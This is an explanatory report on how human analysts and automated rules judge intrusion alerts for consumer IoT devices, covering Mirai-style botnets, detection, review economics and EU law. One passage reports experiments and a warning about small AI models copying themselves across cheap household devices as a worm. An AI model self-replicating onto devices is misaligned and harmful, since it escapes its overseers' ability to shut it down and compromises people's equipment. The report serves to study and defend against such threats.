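# Human Analysts in Automated Cybersecurity Decisions for Consumer IoT Devices

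## Consumer devices, automated detection and the people who judge alerts

A consumer Internet of Things (IoT) device is an internet-connected household product other than a computer or phone, such as a camera, router, television or network storage drive. Each contains a small computer, and criminals break into millions of these devices. Security firms, internet providers and device makers try to catch the break-ins with intrusion detection systems, which examine network traffic or device behaviour and raise an alert when they find signs of a possible attack or infection.

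An alert indicates only a suspected problem, so a person or an automated rule has to decide whether to ignore it, investigate further, warn the customer or restrict the connection. An analyst is a person whose job includes making these decisions. Some analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors networks, judges alerts and starts the response. Others work at an internet provider's abuse desk, which deals with customers whose connections send malicious traffic. How much of this work people should do is disputed, but the systems around them are much the same either way.

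### How attackers take over a household device

The standard example is Mirai, malware that three young Americans wrote in 2016 to knock rival Minecraft game servers offline. Bursztein explains in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that an infected device contacted random internet addresses to find other devices that would answer. When one did, Mirai tried to log in with a fixed list of 64 factory-default username and password combinations, the kind that buyers never change. If a login worked, the malware reported the device to a command-and-control server, a machine that the attackers ran. The device then received a copy of Mirai and began scanning too.

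The Mirai malware formed a botnet, a large group of infected devices under one operator's control. It infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day, and *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) puts the botnet's peak at 600,000. On command, the devices carried out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which they all sent traffic to one target at once until real visitors could no longer get through. One such attack hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs at 623 gigabits per second.

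Mirai does not survive a restart, so unplugging an infected camera removes it. But the default password remains, so the next scan can infect the camera again.

Mirai's creators put its code online in autumn 2016, and other criminals have been adapting it ever since. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets at once. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the botnets had infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly fifty times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs. The operators sold access to other criminals, and some attackers demanded extortion payments.

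Botnet operators can make money from television boxes by flooding websites or by running residential proxy services, which rent out household internet addresses so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary home. Fraudsters use these services for account takeovers and fake advertising clicks. Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026) describes a botnet of millions of TV boxes built only to relay traffic, which it does over long-lived encrypted connections. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) attributes the infection of more than 1.3 million set-top boxes to their own manufacturer, Videostrong, which sold access to criminal affiliates.

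Proxy software also gives outsiders a way into the home. A router normally protects the devices behind it by blocking uninvited connections from the internet. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the Kimwolf botnet's operators got around this protection by exploiting a flaw in residential proxy services, which let them reach other Android devices on the same home network as an infected TV box. A household can therefore have an infected device that no scan from outside would find.

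The security firm Zscaler blocked 7.4 million malware transactions involving IoT devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Routers and cameras drew more than 93% of the attacks aimed at specific devices, and Mirai made up 92.9% of the distinct malware payloads (Pogorelec, 2026, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*). These data come from Zscaler's customers, with manufacturing and technology companies drawing most of the attacks, so the percentages do not describe homes.

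Bitdefender, a security firm, and Netgear, a router maker, have data from about 10.4 million homes. *Smart TVs top connected home security risks, report finds* (Sugue, 2026) gives their ranking of devices by share of vulnerabilities observed: televisions at 22.7%, smart plugs at 22.4% and network storage drives at 22%. However, a device can have a vulnerability without ever being infected. Going by known infections, the devices to worry about in a home are routers, cameras, video recorders and cheap Android TV boxes.

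Takedowns have not reduced the supply for long. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that within four months of the March operation, the number of known control servers for Aisuru, one of the four botnets, had more than doubled from its level before the takedown. The count comes from a public database that volunteers contribute to, so it is more reliable evidence that the number rose than of how much it rose.

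### From suspicious traffic to a decision

Detection can happen in four places, and each gives a different view of the home.

Software on the home router gives the closest view of a home's devices because it can tell the television's traffic from the camera's. NETGEAR Armor, which uses Bitdefender's technology, is one example. Such software often sends data to the vendor's cloud, where the company can compare one home with millions of others. Bitdefender's *2025 IoT Security Report* (2025) drew on data from 6.1 million homes, with an average of more than 2,000 attacks per home. The total was 13.6 billion attacks, far more than any staff could judge one at a time.

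An internet provider can observe how much traffic leaves a connection and where it goes, but usually not which device sent it. Proxy traffic is a particular problem. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) describes large American providers as alarmed by this threat, which they know is on their networks but cannot see well.

The fourth source is the abuse feed, a list of apparently infected internet addresses that an outside organisation sends to providers. Many entries come from honeypots, decoy machines that imitate vulnerable devices and record whoever attacks them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a decoy camera, so a device that tries is probably infected or hostile. In January 2026, the internet infrastructure company Akamai used honeypots to detect a campaign that was spreading a Mirai variant and had Tenda home routers among its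 targets. Researchers also watch darknets, which in this field are blocks of unused internet addresses. Any traffic that arrives there is a mistake, a scan or a side effect of an attack elsewhere.

Wherever it runs, detection software relies on two main methods, signatures and anomaly detection. A signature is a pattern known to come from a particular attack. Mirai left an unusually good one, because every probe it sent had a sequence number, normally random, that equalled the address it was probing. Signatures that specific rarely cause false alarms, but they miss attacks that nobody has catalogued yet. Anomaly detection models normal behaviour and flags departures from it, such as a light bulb that starts contacting hundreds of unfamiliar addresses. It can catch new attacks, but it also flags software updates and changes in the family's habits.

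For simple devices, the manufacturer could define normal behavior. *Governance of the Internet of Things (IoT)* (Trautman, Hussein and colleagues, 2020) discusses the Manufacturer Usage Description, a formal statement of what a device is meant to do on a network. Software can check the device's actual behavior against this statement.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, by Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, describes the best-documented route from alert to action in the home setting, based on work with a European provider with several million customers in 2017 and 2018. Suppose a customer's video recorder catches Mirai and starts scanning, and one of its probes reaches a honeypot. Shadowserver, a non-profit that collects such sightings, lists the IP address in its daily report to the provider with the label "Mirai". The provider looks up which customer had that address and quarantines the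 connection in a "walled garden", where the customer can reach only 41 permitted websites and sees a notice about the infection. The provider then emails the customer the same information.

In this process, a listing in a trusted feed was enough to trigger the quarantine. Abuse-desk staff mainly got involved afterwards, when a customer asked for help or was no longer allowed to release the connection without it. In a SOC, an analyst typically triages an alert before any response. Triage is the first judgement, which closes the alert or passes it on for investigation or action. Findings about SOC triage therefore apply to a provider only where a person reviews the case before the provider acts.

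The feed also limited which cases analysts could act on, however skilled they were. The researchers' darknet picked up around 150 infected addresses a day in the provider's consumer network, while the Shadowserver feed showed only about a tenth as many.

### Who judges, and what they can do

Onwubiko and Ouazzane (2022), in *Challenges towards Building an effective Cyber Security Operations Centre*, list the work of SOC staff as monitoring, triage, incident response, threat hunting and forensic investigation. Many centres divide this work into tiers, though the boundaries vary. Tier 1 analysts watch the queue and triage alerts. Tier 2 analysts take the cases that look real, gather more evidence and work out how far an intrusion has spread. Tier 3 analysts handle the hardest cases, search for intrusions that set off no alert and often improve the detection rules. Inside a company, analysts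 can usually read a machine's logs, disconnect it from the network and phone its user.

Abuse-desk staff can see the feed entry, the customer's account, earlier notices and whatever the customer has written to them. They can send a warning and restrict or restore a connection, but they cannot look inside the home. Çetin and colleagues point out that when staff restored a customer's connection, they could not see whether the repair had worked, and learned that it had failed only if a later report listed the customer again.

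A device maker's security team knows the product's software and may receive data from devices in use. It can write an update and sometimes install it remotely on every unit sold, but it knows little about what else is on a customer's network. Owners often need the maker's help to fix a device. Censys explains that the software on a consumer device usually comes as a single sealed package with the maker's digital signature, so an owner cannot replace one faulty component. More than 500,000 machines on the internet still run Boa, a web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. Makers do not issue fixes for products they no longer support.

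The householder is the person at home who owns or manages the device and usually has to repair it. Householders can walk over to a camera, read its label and unplug it, which an analyst cannot do, but they mostly lack technical knowledge. NIST, the American standards agency, describes home users in its *Internet of Things* research pages as increasingly non-technical, with little understanding of the technology or its security implications. An infected router often gives no sign of trouble unless the connection suffers. Some customers in a study by Çetin and colleagues ran antivirus software on their PC to remove an infection from a different device.

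### How a home differs from a company network

According to Onwubiko and Ouazzane, a SOC prepares to monitor a business service by holding workshops, mapping the network, arranging for firewalls and servers to send their logs, and running a round of tests. When an alert later names a machine, the analyst has company records to consult and a reasonable chance of finding out what the machine is and who is responsible for it, though the records are often out of date.

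Nobody does this for a home, and there is no list of its devices. The average household in the Bitdefender and Netgear data has 24. These devices generally share one public internet address because the router sends all their traffic out under its own address. An abuse feed that lists this address therefore doesn't show which device in the household is responsible. Researchers can scan the address for clues, but the clues may not last. When Çetin and colleagues scanned 349 infected addresses to identify the devices, 67 were already offline.

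Getting more data is also difficult. Encryption hides the content of most traffic, and what is left still reveals a good deal about private life, such as when people are at home and when they watch television. A provider also has a much weaker claim to inspect activity in a customer's home than an employer, which can set terms for monitoring its own machines.

To repair a machine, a SOC can often have a colleague reinstall it the same day. In a home, the householder has to change the default password or replace an abandoned product, guided at best by a notice whose writer does not know which device is at fault. The main exception is a provider-supplied router, which the provider can often configure and update remotely.

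Most experiments on analysts took place in companies, which limits how far their findings apply to homes. Findings on how people read a queue of alerts, or tire of it, probably apply quite well to an abuse desk, but those that depend on an analyst looking up further evidence apply much less because that evidence is often unavailable.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Any detector, and any analyst, can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

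| | Device is compromised | Device is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive | False positive (false alarm) |
| **Not flagged** | False negative (missed compromise) | True negative |

Sensitivity is the share of real compromises that the detector catches, which is true positives divided by the total of the left-hand column. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, which is false positives divided by the total of the right-hand column. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real compromises, which is true positives divided by the total of the top row. The false-alarm share is the share of flagged cases that are harmless, which equals one minus precision.

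If a detector flags 8 of 10 compromised devices and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones, its sensitivity is 80% and its false-positive rate is 2%. Of the 28 devices it flags, 8 are compromised, so its precision is 29% and its false-alarm share is 71%.

Papers on intrusion detection use "false alarm rate" for both the share of harmless cases that are flagged and the share of alerts that are false. The same detector could therefore have a false alarm rate of 2% by the first measure and 71% by the second. Readers need to check whether the denominator is all harmless cases or all alerts. The 71% matters for an analyst's daily work, because the analyst sees only what the detector has flagged.

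The results also depend on whether a study counts alerts, devices or households as cases, because one infected camera can set off hundreds of alerts. Sensitivity is the hardest of these figures to establish in homes because it requires knowing about compromises that nobody flagged. Comparing two sources, as Çetin and colleagues did with their darknet, can show that a feed misses many compromises, but not how many both sources missed.

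## Choosing which decisions a person should make

An internet provider or security vendor must settle in advance who decides what to do when a detector flags a household. It has four main options. Under automatic action, software blocks traffic or restricts the connection as soon as the alert arrives. Automatic action with appeal starts the same way, but the householder can object and get the connection back. Under analyst approval, software takes no action until an analyst has judged the alert. The fourth option is to ask the householder, for example by sending a phone message to check whether anyone at home is using the camera.

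| Arrangement | Speed | Undoing a mistake | Main cost of error | Who supplies missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | Seconds | Only if the operator notices | A harmless household stays cut off | Nobody |
| Automatic action with appeal | Seconds | Householder objects afterwards | A short outage, or an infected household that releases itself | Householder, after the action |
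| Analyst approval | Minutes to days | Analyst stops many mistakes beforehand | The attack continues during the wait | Analyst, from account history and other alerts |
| Asking the householder | Whenever the householder answers | Householder can stop a mistake beforehand | Nobody answers, or the answer is wrong | Householder, before the action |

Software can act within seconds, but only on the information in the traffic. The householder knows other relevant facts, such as that the family bought a new television yesterday, but may not read the message until the evening.

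The harm from an error also depends on the action. Mistakenly blocking one camera's traffic to a known control server barely affects the household, and software can lift the block at once. Quarantining the whole connection also cuts off the work laptop and perhaps a medical alarm, and restoring service later does not undo the harm from a missed call. An operator could therefore automate the block but still require human approval for the quarantine.

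In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor advises designers to keep people out of security decisions where possible, since software is generally more accurate and predictable and does not get bored. Early antivirus programs prompted the user to choose what to do about every virus they found. Later ones repaired or isolated infected files by default, so users no longer had to make a decision they had no basis for making.

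Her method has four steps. The designer lists every point where security depends on a person, automates what can be automated, works out how people might fail at the remaining tasks, and supports them with better warnings, tools or training. The designer can then repeat the steps. If people turn out to do a task worse than an imperfect tool rejected the first time, the tool is worth reconsidering.

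Cranor recommends that designers ask whether users have expertise or information that would lead to a better decision than an automated default. Householders can usually judge better than a default whether someone in the house is moving the camera, but usually not whether a burst of connections is a Mirai scan. Her framework is a checklist for designers, and she acknowledges that its usefulness still needs validation.

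### The argument that home detection needs the householder

In the 2020 position paper *Network Security for Home IoT Devices Must Involve the User*, De Carli and Mignano concluded that a home intrusion detection system needs human involvement because detectors are wrong too often, owners should keep control of their devices, and some repairs have to be done by hand.

De Carli and Mignano's evidence on errors comes from Kitsune, a detector that learns to reconstruct normal traffic and flags traffic it reconstructs badly. They used its developers' tests on nine attacks to estimate its precision, which they call the Bayesian detection rate. They assumed that each attack happens once a day and lasts ten minutes, and that the detector judges traffic one minute at a time. A day then has 10 attack minutes and 1,430 harmless ones.

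On these assumptions, precision ranged from 0.4% to 65% across the nine attacks, with a median of 43%. A system that blocked traffic at every alert would be wrong more often than right for the median attack. The lowest precision, 0.4%, is worse than the 0.7% expected from picking minutes at random.

The paper describes its assumptions as an oversimplification, and the result depends heavily on them. If attacks occur once a month instead of once a day, the same detector's median precision falls from 43% to about 2%. If an infected camera scans the internet for half of every day, median precision rises to about 99%. Botnet infections are often closer to the camera example, because an infected device may scan for hours. The estimate also treats each flagged minute as a separate decision, whereas a real system could wait for several flagged minutes before acting. The 43% figure is therefore good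 evidence that a single anomaly alert is weak grounds for blocking, but it does not give the error rate of a complete system.

The point about control is a value judgement. People already find home security frustrating and rely on knowledgeable friends, and a system that takes the television offline for no visible reason would add to their frustration. The third reason is practical, since someone may have to change a setting, install new firmware (the device's built-in software) or restart the device.

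Two hypothetical cases in the paper show what a householder can contribute. In one, the software detects unusual bursts of activity from a living-room camera and asks the owner whether she is using it. She isn't, and when she looks, the camera is turning by itself. She suspects an abusive former partner is controlling the camera, so she disables it. The software could not have determined from traffic data alone that nobody at home was moving the camera.

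In the other, a smart fridge starts sending denial-of-service traffic, and the software finds that the fridge's old firmware has a known flaw. The software can reach a verdict without help, and the owner only has to reset the fridge and update it.

In the camera case, the message might go to the attacker if the abusive partner still lived there and held the account. De Carli and Mignano list warnings in households with several users as an open problem.

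In a trial with simulated incidents, ten college students rated their likelihood of using such a system at home at 3.6 out of 5 on average. One said that with frequent alerts they would "simply stop using the internet". The authors consider the sample too small to generalize from, but the complaint is a reason to ask the householder only when the answer could change the decision.

### Newer detectors and the three reasons

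*SunBlock*, a more recent detector by Safronov, Mandalari and colleagues, is a harder test of the argument. It runs entirely on an ordinary home router and combines fixed filtering rules with an anomaly detector that learns from the past seven days of the home's traffic. The researchers set up ten consumer IoT devices in a space like a two-bedroom flat and used a small computer to imitate nine kinds of threat, including floods of traffic, network scans and a camera uploading video to an unauthorised server.

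SunBlock detected all nine and blocked most within about five seconds, faster than any analyst could. The exceptions were the unauthorised upload, which took about ten seconds, and a test in which one smart speaker appeared to send another's traffic, which took about fifty.

However, the nine-out-of-nine result is partly due to the design, because the researchers had added rules against flooding, scanning and unencrypted web traffic, which cover most of the threats in their own test. More importantly for the first reason, they report that normal devices kept working but give no false-positive rate. They cite an earlier evaluation of the anomaly method, in which the area under the curve for infected devices was 0.95. This means the method ranks a randomly chosen infected device as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 95% of the time. It does not give the share of alerts that would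 be real in a home where infections are rare.

Real attacks are rare among alerts in company networks too. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on alert screening, cites measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. The survey also found that few studies had tested their systems in working SOCs. The 0.01% figure does not carry over to homes, which have different devices and detectors, but there too, when real compromises are rare, most alarms are false even at a low false-positive rate.

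The objection from precision therefore still holds for anomaly detection, but it is much weaker for evidence with few innocent explanations, such as a camera trying factory passwords on a decoy machine. The provider that Çetin and colleagues studied quarantined customers based only on reports of such behavior.

Better detectors do not settle who should have control, though that question may matter less than the 2020 paper suggests. Owners can agree to automatic blocking when they install a product, and they can appeal decisions afterwards. Those decisions also affect other people, since an infected camera may be attacking someone else's website. Safronov and colleagues themselves suggest asking the user to confirm what to do about each threat until the system has learned to decide alone. When discussing extra user input, they also note that home users are not typically security experts.

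The need for manual repair is still the strongest reason to involve a person. SunBlock can stop a camera's malicious traffic, but it cannot change the camera's password. The householder is therefore needed for the repair but not for the decision to block, since software can contain the device first and prompt the householder to fix it later.

### Speed, scale and the products on sale

The strongest reasons for automatic action are speed and the number of attacks. An infected device can join an attack before anyone opens the alert. Bitdefender alone counted billions of attacks on homes, and a person can judge only a limited number of alerts well in a day.

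Yet the automatic products that households could buy did badly in the most thorough independent test. *Protected or Porous* (Mandalari, Haddadi et al., 2023) tested eight popular home-security products on the European market, including ones from Bitdefender, McAfee and F-Secure. In a laboratory with 79 consumer IoT devices, the researchers launched more than 4,000 automated attacks and other threats, using only threats that at least three of the makers said their products could detect. Each product ran on its default settings, and a script checked its phone app for a warning after each threat. The researchers concluded that the products provided "very little protection and coverage".

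Safronov and colleagues combined those results for the same nine threats they used on SunBlock. At least one of the eight products detected port scanning, operating-system scanning and two kinds of flood. None detected the other five threats, including the unauthorised upload and private data sent without encryption. In slides presented at RIPE, a forum for network operators, Mandalari also reported that the products correctly identified only a small percentage of the devices in the home. A product that cannot identify a device has a poor basis for judging what is normal for it.

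These products were on sale in 2023 and may have improved since. But the test also exposes a limit of human review, because an analyst who approves or rejects alerts can correct false alarms but cannot catch a compromise that raised no alert. Where missed compromises are the main problem, spending on better detection may do more good than spending on reviewers.

The possibility of self-replicating AI is a newer argument for speed. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic warned that small AI models might be months away from copying themselves between cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, explain that such a program would have no central point to shut off and could work out how to run on unfamiliar devices. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got itself or another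 model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes two experiments. In one, researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly. In the other, they placed an AI worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, on one of eight simulated Android machines. Among the freely downloadable models, only GLM-5.2, which is much too large for a TV box, completed every step, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence. If small models keep improving at their past pace, the researchers expect one to reach GLM-5.2's level before 2027.

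Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, considers the experiment "engineered to succeed", Nolan reports. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the models, that the researchers had told the models to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The experiment did not test whether the models could break into a machine, so his objection is fair on that point. It is less reassuring for devices that still have factory passwords, because Mirai broke into such devices without any AI.

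Speed is the most important detail in the warning for human review. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days. Gizmodo reports a similar pace for another experimental AI worm, which took about five days to infect half of a test network. An analyst could spend an hour on an early case without letting the worm spread much further. But a worm that doubled every three days could grow from one device to a million in two months, and by then no team could review each one.

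A worm that adapts to each device would leave fewer fixed signatures, so detectors would have to rely more on anomalies, which produce the uncertain alerts that analysts are needed to judge. Anthropic's warning therefore supports having analysts study the first cases and turn what they learn into automatic rules. The company advises making systems harder to infect and preparing for replicators that never go away, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

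### When a review is worth its cost

Whether an alert should go to an analyst depends on how likely it is to be real and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the flagged device is compromised. Suppose that missing a compromise carries a loss of 80, quarantining an uncompromised household a loss of 20, and a review a loss of 2. These values are illustrative and in arbitrary units. Suppose also that the analyst has 85% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, and that the operator follows the analyst's verdict.

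The expected cost of each choice is then:

- Ignore the alert: 80p
- Quarantine automatically: 20(1 − p)
- Ask an analyst: 2 + (0.15 × 80p) + (0.10 × 20(1 − p)) = 4 + 10p

The formula for the analyst adds the price of the review, the 15% of compromises the analyst misses and the 10% of harmless households the analyst wrongly quarantines.

Review costs less than ignoring the alert when 4 + 10p < 80p, or when p is above about 0.06. It costs less than automatic quarantine when 4 + 10p < 20 − 20p, or when p is below about 0.53. The operator should therefore have a person review the alert when p is between those values.

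| Probability of compromise | Ignore | Quarantine | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.3 | 19.9 | 4.0 | Ignore |
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 19.0 | 4.5 | Ignore |
| 0.20 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 | Review |
| 0.43 | 34.4 | 11.4 | 8.3 | Review |
| 0.65 | 52.0 | 7.0 | 10.5 | Quarantine |
| 0.90 | 72.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 | Quarantine |

The rows for 0.004, 0.43 and 0.65 use the lowest, median and highest Kitsune estimates, which are for single minutes of traffic. If they also applied to whole alerts, alerts from the same detector would need all three responses, depending on the attack. In the SOC where 0.01% of alerts were linked to attacks, reviewing every alert would cost 4 per alert, compared with an expected loss of 0.008 per alert. Software has to discard or group most of these alerts before a person looks at any.

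A review is most valuable at p = 0.20, where ignoring and quarantining both cost 16. If the price of a review rises from 2 to 12, the total cost of asking an analyst becomes 14 + 10p, which at p = 0.20 is also 16. At every other value of p, either ignoring or quarantining is cheaper. The range in which review pays has shrunk to a single point where it merely breaks even. Other changes move the range or narrow it:

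| Change to the original example | Review is cheapest for p between |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.06 and 0.53 |
| The analyst catches 60% of compromises and wrongly flags 30% of harmless cases | 0.15 and 0.26 |
| An easy appeal cuts the cost of a wrongful quarantine to 5 | 0.04 and 0.15 |
| Waiting for the review costs another 10 if the device is compromised | 0.07 and 0.40 |
| The operator counts only 10 of the cost of a miss | 0.38 and 0.82 |

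The weaker analyst is probably more realistic for homes, because abuse-desk staff have less evidence than SOC analysts and may repeat the detector's mistakes. AI agents that do part of the investigation could widen the range of decisions worth sending to a person by reducing the work each review takes, if their errors do not make the verdicts worse.

An appeal reduces the harm of a wrongful quarantine. If a customer can get back online in a few minutes, automatic quarantine has the lowest expected loss once the probability of infection reaches about 0.15, instead of 0.53. How well this works depends on the provider's release procedure, since customers with infected devices can use an easy appeal too.

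The last row of the table covers who is harmed. An infected camera does much of its damage to the websites it attacks, not to the provider or the household. A provider that counts only its own losses will ignore alerts that society would want it to review.

All of this assumes that p is well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of alerts with a stated probability of 60% are real. If a detector reports 0.60 for a group of alerts of which only 30% are real, the rule recommends automatic quarantine at an expected cost of 14 per alert, although a review would have cost 7. Underestimates also raise costs. If the detector reports 0.03 for alerts of which 15% are real, the operator ignores them at an expected cost of 12 each, although a review would have cost 5.5.

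A detector is likely to be poorly calibrated when its training data contain a far higher share of attacks than real homes do. Suppose half the training cases were attacks, and the detector learned to report 0.90 for a certain pattern. In a network where 1% of cases are compromised, the probability of compromise given that pattern is only about 0.08. The operator would automatically quarantine these households instead of sending them to an analyst, and would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. Before using the rule, an operator needs to compare the detector's probabilities with confirmed outcomes from its own customers.

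### What European law requires

The cheapest choice may be unlawful. In the European Union, four laws affect these decisions, and none requires an analyst to approve every quarantine.

The open-internet regulation of 2015 generally forbids internet providers from blocking or restricting traffic. Article 3(3) allows exceptions where necessary to preserve the security of the network, of the services on it or of customers' equipment, and only for as long as necessary. This gives a provider grounds to quarantine an infected camera, whether software or a person makes the decision. In its guidelines, BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, accepts continuous monitoring for threats but expects the provider to intervene only when it detects a concrete one, so a Mirai probe is stronger legal grounds than a vague anomaly score. The time limit also means the provider needs a way to tell when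 the danger is over.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The text does not settle whether a quarantine has such an effect. Ten minutes offline probably does not, but several days might for someone who works from home.

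If Article 22 does apply, the provider can still automate the decision if this is necessary for its contract with the customer, the customer has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer must be able to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A button that restores the connection may not meet these requirements, so a provider that quarantines automatically would be wise to have staff who can hear an appeal.

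Token human approval does not exempt a decision from the rule. In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an analyst who approves whatever the detector recommends would probably not count as meaningful human involvement.

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out a more detailed duty of human oversight, but only for high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, which would rule out a provider's detector built only for that purpose. A detector inside a router could also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, but only if it serves a safety function and the product needs an outside assessment. Article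 14 therefore appears not to cover most detectors of the kind described here. A list of fixed signatures written by people may not meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to device makers and has the strictest deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability in their product is being actively exploited, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also cover products sold before 11 September 2026.

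A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The maker's security team therefore needs someone who can judge within a day, including at weekends, whether an odd pattern in device data meets that standard. The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk.

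## How many alerts analysts can judge well

An operator that sends alerts to analysts has to know roughly how many will arrive and how many of those will be real. It can estimate both from the share of homes infected and the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a provider monitors N homes. Let p be the base rate, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. There are pN infected homes, and the detector flags spN of them. There are (1 − p)N clean homes, and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Precision is the infected share of everything flagged, so N cancels out:

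precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied Bayes' rule to computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who get a wrong result far outnumber the sick.

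Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of them at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. The false-positive rate matters more because it applies to almost every record.

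If 1,500 of one million homes (0.15%) are infected, a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1,425 infected homes and about 9,985 clean ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore about 12.5%. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 1,900 hours, or 238 eight-hour shifts, to judge them all.

| Homes infected | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Shifts |
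|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% | 238 |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 1,425 | 999 | 59% | 50 |
| 0.005% | 1% | 48 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 209 |
| 0.005% | 0.1% | 48 | 1,000 | 4.5% | 22 |

Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would increase precision from 12.5% to 59%, while raising sensitivity to 100% would increase it only to 13%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.14% at the higher base rate and about 0.0048% at the lower one.

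The shift counts cover a single pass over the homes, so the number of analysts a provider needs also depends on how often the detector produces a new batch of alerts. For the first row, a daily batch would require 238 analysts on duty each day, while about 12 full-time analysts could keep up with a monthly batch. The ten minutes per alert is also an assumption. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour, which would halve the number of shifts.

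### Where the two base rates come from

The 0.15% figure comes from a free Japanese service that checks people's connections for infected devices. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that 171 of the service's 114,747 users were infected over 27 months. The service counted users as infected if their internet address had contacted the researchers' honeypots or darknet in the previous 24 hours.

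The 0.005% is a rougher figure. The darknet that Çetin and colleagues used picked up about 150 Mirai-infected addresses a day at a provider with "several million customers". If that means three million, about 0.005% of customers were infected on a given day.

One estimate is thirty times the other, probably for several reasons. People who visit a diagnostic site have chosen to be tested, perhaps because something seemed wrong. The Japanese service looked for any malware that reached its sensors, while the darknet count covered only Mirai. Some users also ran the check more than once, which gave them more chances to test positive. The estimates also come from different countries and years.

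Both figures could also be too low for compromises in general. A television box that only relays proxy traffic may never contact a honeypot or a darknet, so neither method would count it. A provider should therefore treat 0.15% and 0.005% as examples and estimate the rate in its own network for the kind of compromise its detector is meant to find.

### Whether false alarms make people worse at judging

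Axelsson also feared that frequent false alarms would teach a security officer to ignore every alarm, even when there were few enough to check them all. Studies of power stations, mills and ships had suggested to him that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. Nobody had yet tested this in intrusion detection.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reports a study of 52 volunteers from a university's computing courses, mailing lists and IT security office. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two cities too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time between the logins. An innocent explanation might be a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

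Each alert showed the two cities, the numbers of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, the hours between logins and the likelihood that the user had a VPN. Participants could also open a playbook with travel times and advice. They then chose whether to escalate the alert to a senior analyst. Nobody told them how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

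The researchers excluded one person who failed an attention check and analysed the other 51. For 25 of them, half the alerts were false. The other 26 saw 43 false alerts and 7 true ones, so 86% of their alerts were false.

| Result | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Median sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Mean share of alerts judged correctly | 0.75 | 0.76 |
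| Mean time per alert | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not. The abstract describes precision in the 86% group as "47% lower", but the difference between 0.80 and 0.33 is 47 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms.

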